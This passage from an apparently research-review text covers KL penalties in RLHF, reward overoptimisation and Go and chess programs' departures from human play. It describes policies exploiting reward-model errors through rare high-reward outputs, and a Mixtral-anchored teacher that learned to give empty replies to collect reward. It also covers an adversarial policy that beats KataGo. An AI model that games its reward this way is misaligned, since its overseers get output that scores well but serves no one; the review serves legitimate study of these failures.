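RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL distance is therefore a poor measure of how hard a policy has been optimised unless the method is known. In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the anchor. Its effect was like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. They also noted that very small, well-aimed changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

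Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how large the KL budget should be. In their model, the true rewards of different outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the anchor is at most

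σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further departure cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Because M appears inside a logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The team tested the relationship on reward models trained with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and it accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

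Improving the reward model can also make the penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give cautious estimates. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those without one under the original reward model, but worse under the cautious one. In that experiment, at least, staying close to the anchor helped only by protecting against errors in the reward.

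### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A KL penalty protects poorly against a reward model that makes a few enormous mistakes. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a reward of 10,000 to an output that the human-trained model produces one time in a million. A policy could produce that output one time in a thousand and otherwise behave exactly as the human-trained model would. This would add about 10 to the expected reward but only 0.006 nats to the KL divergence.

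Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. With such rewards, a policy can always reach the same average reward with less KL divergence by aiming for a rarer, larger value. Some policy therefore reaches any average reward, however large, within any KL limit, however small. If the extreme rewards come from errors, that policy may be no better than the anchor. The formula for π* also fails for heavy-tailed rewards, because Z is infinite.

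Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher real quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's real quality. The proof assumes that real quality has no upper limit and is itself light-tailed.

They examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and the best one was extremely improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its anchor and gain less than 0.03 in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, which were fairly small. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can still be wrong about which answers deserve the maximum.

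Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising differences in the situations a policy reaches instead of the actions it takes, because a few unusual actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues argue that the weakness they found remains if this penalty also uses KL divergence.

### Distance from an imitator and distance from people

Designers who want to anchor a planner to human behaviour have only a model that imitates the human policy, not the policy itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a planner can stay close to such a model and still behave in ways that people never would.

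Suppose people never take action B, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because its data cannot rule it out. The KL divergence of people from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. A planner that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people, because it sometimes does B. A planner that always does B has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator. Training an imitator to predict people penalises it heavily for missing actions they take, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to actions they never take.

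The paper's main theorem is about an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that could be predicting the demonstrator's actions, gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L), and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more data. Suppose that some event E now happens for the first time. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. For every program, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts the actions of a planner that pursues a high reward.
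2. The variant needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward and search for a good plan. If this takes Δ extra bits, the variant's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until E, so no amount of earlier data can favour the original over the variant.
4. When E happens, the variants therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking planner gives it.

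The planner's total KL divergence from the imitator over all its future actions is then at most Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ is the length of the extra code in bits. If that code is 100 bits long, the limit is about 69 nats, even if the people in the data would never act like this planner.

More human data hardly helps, because it cannot distinguish the programs before E occurs. It can only leave fewer simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, since even the arrival of a particular moment counts as a new event. A planner could follow the imitator without penalty until such an event, then use its whole budget for departing from the imitator.

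They also considered total variation distance, which depends on differences between probabilities rather than their ratios, and found that it does worse. Under that limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the anchor copies people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the anchor gives zero probability.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. Although no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, and suggest being wary of the same problem as real systems come closer to it.

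Some present-day imitators have the opposite fault of being too certain about what an expert would do in situations far from their training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in neural networks trained to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. The networks became more certain away from the demonstrations, when they should have become less certain. This can make the KL penalty very large. If the planner and the imitator each choose a movement from a normal distribution of the same width, and their means differ by 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 50 nats at 0.01. The penalty pulled the robots towards poor guesses and made learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this by replacing the network with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows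 away from its data.

In unfamiliar situations, a KL penalty can be far too weak or far too strong, depending on how the imitation model generalizes beyond its training data.

### A teacher trained to please a student

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of their argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The base model played a student in a written conversation, and a second policy, trained by RL with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, played the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a classifier rated the reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more replies and more reward.

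A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the teacher learned nothing. The researchers instead gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and let training determine where to use it.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The teacher used most of the budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained a run of empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not reliably produce this empty exchange, but it used nearly the whole budget moving towards it and partly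 succeeded.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first-named teacher.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was further from people than from Mixtral, as their theory suggests.

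They then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. The teacher still gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

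This is a small experiment, with one reward, six training runs and a seventh that the team discarded because it earned too little reward. The base model is also weak by current standards. The experiment does not test the theory's claim that reward-maximising strategies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. It does show that a model can incur a penalty once, when it enters a pattern its anchor would rarely start, and then almost no further penalty for continuing it.

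### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that still fit the human data well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models remain, and they give action A probabilities of 0.8, 0.99 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0. The imitator takes A with probability 0.8 and never takes B. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person what to do.

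If the imitator's set of models includes one that describes the demonstrators correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. A planner within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrators, and under any finite limit it can't do something they would never do. With high probability, the set keeps the correct model if that model was a candidate from the start and the imitator discards models slowly enough. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number.

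Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of differently trained networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all important possibilities. They also expect that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit a system's abilities.

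Even if the human-trained model imitates people perfectly, a penalty for departing from it limits only how far the planner departs from human behavior, and the reward determines the direction. If one human teacher in 22,000 responds with silence and another one in 22,000 gives an unusually good explanation, a planner allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from the model could choose either response every time.

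## Unfamiliar moves and openings in Go and chess

Theory can limit how far a planner may move from human play, but only game records show how far programs have actually moved. Go and chess suit this comparison well because people have recorded their games for centuries. However, the records are observations rather than controlled experiments. One startling move shows that a program can depart from human play, but not how often it does. A program may play a familiar opening because it learned from human examples or because the rules of the game make that opening strong.

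### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players usually avoided such moves because they let the opponent secure territory along the side. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee had regarded AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

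The 1 in 10,000 figure for Move 37 comes from a model of human play, and the human games in AlphaGo's original training data came from amateurs, so it is a poor guide to what a top professional might do. A Go position at that stage offers around 300 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of those 200 about once in every 50 turns. Very unlikely moves are therefore fairly common, but most of them are probably mistakes, and Move 37 was unusual because it was also strong.

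Judging from the program's design rather than a log of the search, AlphaGo must have chosen move 37 because of its value estimates. Under the selection rule, a prior this low gives a move almost no help. After 100,000 simulations, half of them on the move, its bonus would be about 0.000003 on a scale from −1 to +1. AlphaGo normally played the move it had examined most, so the search must have kept returning to move 37 because it rated the resulting positions above the alternatives. The program was still influenced by human play, because its value network had learned from games played by networks first trained on human games.

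Two games later, Lee's 78th move, which Google rated as equally unlikely, wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that the move impressed the commentators and disrupted the program's play. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79. In posts reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, he added that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87.

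One explanation, given by the forum contributor Uberdude in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, is that the search had hardly examined move 78 because its prior was so low, so AlphaGo had little earlier analysis to reuse when the move came. This can explain why the program did not foresee the move, but not what happened next, because the prior no longer mattered once the stone was on the board. AlphaGo could search again before moves 79, 81, 83 and 85, and apparently its estimate stayed high throughout.

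In a talk in the Netherlands in June 2016, Aja Huang of the DeepMind team attributed the failure to the policy network, which had not guided the search to the right continuation. Huang said that a newer version answered move 78 correctly and kept its lead. More training seems to have been the main remedy. Huang's explanation fits the later moves better than the rarity of move 78 does, but it is probably incomplete. The value network also had to overrate the positions that the wrong replies led to for the search to stay with them, and Hassabis's figures suggest that it did.

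Move 78 may not have worked against a stronger opponent. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a post by AI Sensei, which sells computer reviews of Go games, reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the move. KataGo learned by self-play, but it differs from AlphaGo in many other ways, so its better answer does not show that human data caused AlphaGo's failure. The episode does show that people sometimes play moves to which a model of human play gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a prior trained on human games can be a poor guide to a human opponent.

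### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its training record shows which human habits can arise from the rules of Go alone. Go players know many joseki, standard corner sequences that they expect to give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues show five joseki common in professional play that also appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play during its three days of training. They report when each one first appeared. In a run of millions of games, a first appearance could have happened by chance, so they also plot how often each sequence occurred over the course of training.

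The corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. After 10 hours, its most common sequence included a weak move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters an opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge, a sequence professionals also play often. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and preferred that instead. A comparison with professionals would therefore have found a similarity in this sequence at 47 hours but a difference a little later.

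The five familiar joseki are selected examples. Silver and colleagues do not report how many other joseki the program never found, so we can't infer from these examples what share of human corner play follows from the rules.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in an order that only partly matched how people learn it. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, which Silver and colleagues compare to a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. But it was slow to understand ladders, which are among the first things people learn. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it, and the chase zigzags across the board until it meets the edge or another stone, so a single stone on the far side can decide the outcome. A teacher can quickly explain this to a beginner,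 but AlphaGo Zero had to learn it from wins and losses. Its search of 1,600 simulations may also have rarely followed a long ladder to its end.

### Chess openings found without human games

Silver and colleagues examined the 12 chess openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. Choosing openings by their popularity with humans avoided selecting only those that AlphaZero had found. AlphaZero, starting from random play, discovered all 12 and played each frequently during training. It also beat Stockfish overall in 100-game matches from each opening, so it could handle the resulting positions.

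McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared AlphaZero's development with five centuries of human games in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They trained the program three times from different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the chance events in training. They measured how widely play was spread over White's 20 possible first moves using entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. The last column below gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

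| Source of first moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million training steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with almost no preferences among opening moves and gradually narrowed its choice. Early human players nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares (1.e4), and only later generations took up the alternatives. This contrast is less meaningful than it seems, because AlphaZero began at the maximum possible entropy, so any preference it learned had to lower it, while the early human games were close to the minimum. The early human records are also thin, with only 135 games before 1800.

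Both histories arrived at many of the same moves, which is more telling. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) summarises the chess result as AlphaZero coming to prefer common human first moves in roughly human proportions. The entropies suggest a looser match, since AlphaZero's choices remained more widely spread. Part of that spread is artificial, because AlphaZero's prior gives every first move at least a small probability after learning from training games with added noise and some random choice of moves.

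The familiar openings appeared quite suddenly. AlphaZero first learned roughly what the pieces are worth, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability it gave to the four most common human replies to 1.e4 rose from about 20% to 80%. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik noticed a similar order when he studied games between successive versions, before seeing any of the other measurements. The earliest version he studied lost games by misjudging exchanges of pieces, and later improvements had more to do with king safety. Human beginners also learn piece values early.

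The runs did not agree on everything. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that people have studied for centuries, Black has two main replies on the third move. One develops a knight and leads to the Berlin Defence. The other advances a pawn to a6. McGrath and colleagues give the prior probabilities from four runs:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
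| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

The four runs split evenly between the two moves, although they used the same rules, algorithm and settings. McGrath and colleagues find this unsurprising, because chess theorists see little difference in strength between the moves. Human players long thought the Berlin Defence was slightly worse for Black, and changed their minds only after Kramnik championed it at the highest level.

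The Ruy Lopez helps separate the effects of human data from those of the task. When one move is clearly better, separate training runs should converge on it, and people will tend to find it too if they play long enough. But if two moves are about equally good, chance or early experience can determine which one a program prefers. A program that began by imitating human games full of a6 might keep preferring it unless self-play favored another move. However, finding a6 in one such program would be weak evidence of human influence, because two runs without human games also settled on it. One would have to compare many runs with human games to many without.

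### Why rediscovery counts as evidence

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied the 12 openings. People and the program probably both arrived at them because moves such as 1.e4 bring pieces into play and contest the centre, which helps any player win.

AlphaZero's openings may reflect its human designers' choices as well as the game itself. The designers chose its network, search and training settings, and McGrath and colleagues caution that their findings depend on settings they picked because these gave the strongest play. A different algorithm might have found the openings in a different order or missed some. Still, none of those choices includes a list of openings, and they are unlikely to have led AlphaZero to a dozen openings popular with humans for reasons unrelated to winning.

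Like the match rates in Go, this shows that the task alone can make a program's play resemble human play, though human data may still add to the resemblance in a program trained on them.

### Concepts that rarely appear in human games

Similar moves can come from different reasoning, so McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network. They tested whether a simple linear formula could predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the numbers the network computes for a position. It could for many concepts, often more accurately than a formula using a plain description of the board. This shows that the network contains information about these concepts, but not that it uses the information as a person would. Because the method starts from human concepts, it also can't find ideas that people have no name for.

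In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal space, written as a list of numbers v. They first collected positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version's expected score against the other was only about 61%, so the disagreements probably involved difficult ideas.

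From each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a line of play that it prefers and others that it considers worse. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers at the same step of a preferred and a worse line, the method looks for the v that minimises

Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The condition requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

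This produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the team collected other positions that satisfied the same condition and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that agreed with the finished program's first choice in fewer than 20% of those positions. They kept a concept only if this training helped the earlier version on new positions of the same kind more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

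The novelty test compared AlphaZero's games with games by human grandmasters. The team passed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which the network's activations varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k of the human directions, then from k of AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the previous stage.

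A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than the grandmasters' games, when AlphaZero's own network represents both. It does not show that no person has ever had the idea, since grandmasters may know a plan but rarely get the chance to use it.

The team then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

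| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut's team acknowledges that the players may also simply have learned to expect strange moves, and calls the result a proof of concept.

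AlphaZero's play in the puzzles seems to be new in how it combines familiar ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this position for a long-term advantage was unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that people learn which ideas suit which kinds of position and then tend not to consider the others, while AlphaZero moves more freely between them.

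### Human play as a moving target

How strange a program's play looks also depends on which human games it is compared with. Google DeepMind writes that AlphaGo's move 37 "upended centuries of traditional wisdom". The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported during the match that people were starting to rethink moves they had considered bad. Researchers can use Go records to measure how much professional play changed afterward.

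According to Beheim, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that new opening moves increased markedly in human games from 2018 to 2021, and that players' decisions improved. Beheim's own study covers 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. It classifies each game by its first two moves, counting openings as the same if they match when the board is rotated or reflected. Players used only 256 such openings, and the eight most common account for 90% of the games.

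Beheim measured how much openings changed from one period to the next with a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The divergence rose sharply in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Openings changed far more in the early 20th century, when young professionals in Japan tried radically new ones, most of which had vanished by the 1990s. The main families of openings have hardly changed since the mid-20th century, and no new ones appeared after strong programs arrived. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's play would have looked far more revolutionary to players in 1916 than it did in 2016.

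Both studies can be right, because a professional may begin with the same two moves as before and then choose a new continuation in the corner. Shin and colleagues would count that as new, but it would not change Beheim's main measure. Beheim did find a similar brief rise in the third to fifth moves, but a map of the first 50 moves showed no new clusters. Such broad measures could still miss a change in a single move that matters a lot to experts.

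Beheim treats self-taught programs as a natural experiment on whether human openings are an accident of history. Because the programs learned without human games and still play openings from the main human families, Beheim concludes that centuries of human play had found something real about Go. Professionals now copy programs, which can make agreement between humans and programs misleading. But copying can't explain why programs that never saw human games play openings from families that people established decades before AlphaGo.

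Other parts of human play do look like accidents. In 1996, the great player Go Seigen criticised an eighth move in one opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it soon disappeared from professional games. If a program had played it after that, the move would have looked unfamiliar because of one expert's opinion. Some old openings may also have disappeared because the rules changed and the openings no longer suited the game. Early Chinese games began with four stones in fixed places, and since the 1950s players have routinely given White extra points to make up for moving second.

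Experiments outside Go suggest when people permanently adopt a machine's strategy. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, 177 participants looked for high-scoring paths through small networks, each after watching the previous player's attempt. People tend to avoid paths that begin with a large loss, even when later gains outweigh it. An algorithm without this tendency raised the scores of the people who played directly after it, but the improvement soon disappeared because people copied the moves that looked like large losses less faithfully.

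*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* found a more lasting effect with a similar task. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered the best strategy, which required accepting early losses. When the first generation included three machines that used the strategy, people in the next generation learned it in all 15 groups, and in 9 of them it survived three more generations, to the end of the experiment. The machines had a large advantage, and participants could see the scores before choosing whom to copy. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform about as well as people. Go programs are more like the machines in the later experiment, since their superiority is obvious to anyone who plays them.

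So a low probability under a model of human play should be reported with the period the model covers. DeepMind's estimate for move 37 described human play before AlphaGo. A model trained on professional games from 2024 might give the same move a quite different probability.

### Blind spots left by self-play

A program trained without human games can also miss things that people know. In self-play, both sides favor the same kinds of moves. If neither side plays a certain kind of move, the program rarely reaches the positions that would show the move's value, and its estimates for those positions can stay wrong however many games it plays.

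In some long, complicated joseki (corner sequences), KataGo misjudged important moves that its own games seldom reached. Its developers started some training games from such positions so that self-play could correct the errors. Human knowledge widened the range of positions the program explored without giving it moves to imitate. But this remedy depends on somebody noticing the gap, and people are most likely to notice it in sequences they have already studied.

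*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a weakness in the Go program KataGo that nobody seems to have noticed before. Researchers found it by training a second program to beat KataGo. The second program learned to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The second program did not otherwise play Go well. Human experts learned to use the method against strong programs without a computer's help.

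Human examples would probably not have prevented this failure, because such rings are rare in human games too. But a competent amateur who sees one can count the empty points next to its stones and work out that the ring is in danger. KataGo missed this threat, although it plays better than any professional in ordinary positions.

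## Game-playing systems compared with more, less and no human data

In Go, chess and the strategy game Diplomacy, researchers have varied the amount of human data a program uses, or the weight it gives that data, and measured how its strength and its resemblance to human players changed. They seldom held everything else constant.

### Removing human games from Go

Silver and colleagues also built a player whose network was trained to imitate human games, to compare it with AlphaGo Zero. This player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, even though AlphaGo Zero's network remained worse at predicting professional moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

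The self-taught network, however, was better at predicting who would win professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 (on a scale from 0 to 1) against 0.207 for the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues state the opposite in their main text, but their table shows that the self-taught network did better. The test was slightly unfair to human data, because the researchers gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human games, to keep the network from memorising the results.

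This experiment compares reinforcement learning without imitation to imitation without reinforcement learning, whereas most learned planners use both.

AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, offers a closer comparison with AlphaGo Zero. It used the same learning algorithm, network design and search method, but it imitated human games before it began self-play. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, with two hours of thinking time per player. In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 and Master had 4,858 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from game results. A gap of 327 points predicts that the stronger player wins about 87% of games, close to the 89% that AlphaGo Zero won in the match.

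However, the two programs also differed in other ways. Master used hand-designed board features and evaluated positions partly by rollouts, the quick playouts that the original AlphaGo also used. The human games, the features or the rollouts could each have held Master back, and so could a smaller network or a shorter training run. The human games may even have helped Master, if the features and rollouts did more harm than the games did good. The match shows that a Go program doesn't need human games to surpass the best program that had used them, but it doesn't show that human games limit how strong a program can become.

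Silver and colleagues report how often the self-taught networks and the network trained only on human data matched professionals' moves, but they give no such figure for Master. It is therefore unknown whether Master's initial training on human data left its moves closer to those of professionals than AlphaGo Zero's were.

AlphaGo Zero's more famous result, its 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, is weaker evidence about the effect of human data. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training four different networks on the same self-play games. A newer type of network raised strength by over 600 Elo points, and using one network for both policy and value added about another 600. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than the Lee Sedol version, so design could account for most of the gap. Silver and Hassabis acknowledge that such changes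 helped, but mainly credit the new learning algorithm. Master used that algorithm too, so it can't explain AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master.

### Why AlphaGo searched with a human prior

The original AlphaGo played better with the network that imitated people as its prior than with a copy improved by reinforcement learning, even though the copy was a much stronger player. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks that only imitated people had won 11% of their games against Pachi.

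Silver and colleagues guess that people suggest more varied moves, which fits the way the search works. Suppose the imitation network gives the best move in a position a probability of 5%, and reinforcement learning has cut this to 0.01% in favour of a move that usually wins. If both moves start with the same value, the search first tries the better one after about 20 simulations using the imitation network's probabilities, and after about 10,000 using those from reinforcement learning. A player without search gains by settling on the move that is usually best, but a search can reject doubtful suggestions and so loses more when the network almost rules out a good move.

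One could test this explanation by flattening the improved network's probabilities without changing their order. If diversity is what matters, the flattened network should work at least as well as the human prior. If the human prior still does better, people must be suggesting better alternatives, not just more of them.

However, AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on the improved copy's games than with one trained on the imitation network's games. There were too few human games to train a good value network. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on human games memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When each training position came from a different self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

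But a self-taught prior need not be narrow. The improved copy of AlphaGo's network learned only from wins and losses, which encourages a network to put all its probability on one move. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match how often a search with added noise visited each move, so reasonable alternatives kept some probability. The AlphaGo result is evidence against using a policy narrowed by training on reward as a prior, but it doesn't show whether variety has to come from people.

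### Changing the weight of a human prior

Researchers can also keep the human data and change how closely the search follows it. Jacob and colleagues did this in chess and Go by varying the constant c in the selection rule. The larger c is, the more closely the search follows the prior rather than the value estimates.

The chess experiments used Maia1900, a version of Maia trained on about 10 million Lichess games between players rated 1900 to 1999. The Go experiments used a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Both networks supplied a prior and value estimates, so everything the search used came from human games. The search ran 50 simulations per move. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human's move, and how often the program with search beat the same network without it.

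| Setting | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: games won | Go: human moves matched | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs both stronger and more human-like. The rise in match rates and their later fall are both real, though small, since the standard errors are about 0.1 percentage points. Earlier work on Maia found that adding search made its predictions worse, but that work used settings from a standard chess engine, which let the search move further from the human prior.

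The most likely reason for the rise is that people plan too. A network that picks a move without looking ahead misses tactics that a player would see by planning a few moves ahead. Two results support this. The gain was larger for stronger players, who presumably plan more. With the best setting, it was 0.2 percentage points when predicting players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The gain also grew when players had more time to think. For players rated 1900, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of about half a point.

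A search could also match more human moves without resembling human thought. Good players often find the best move, so anything that makes a program play better will also make it match more of their moves, up to a point. The ratings fit this explanation as well as the first one. Thinking time doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since people play better when they have longer to think.

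The fall at low c follows from the KL penalty implicit in the search, whose weight λ is about c/7 after 50 simulations. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%. The formula for the exact solution gives B as much weight as A when B's value is higher by 1.6λ. At c = 2, this gap is 0.46 on the scale from −1 to +1, or about 23 percentage points of winning chance. At c = 0.5, it is 0.11, or about 6 points. At c = 10, it is 2.3, which is more than the whole scale, so B could never get as much weight as A. With a low c, the search departs from people's usual choice for small advantages that a human player would often overlook and that may be errors in the value estimates.

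Jacob and colleagues also measured the probability that the search gave to the move the human played. For Maia1900, the geometric mean of this probability rose from 23.7% without search to 24.2% at c = 2, and fell to 21.7% at c = 0.5. The whole distribution of moves, like the first choice, therefore became more human-like at c = 2 and less so at c = 0.5.

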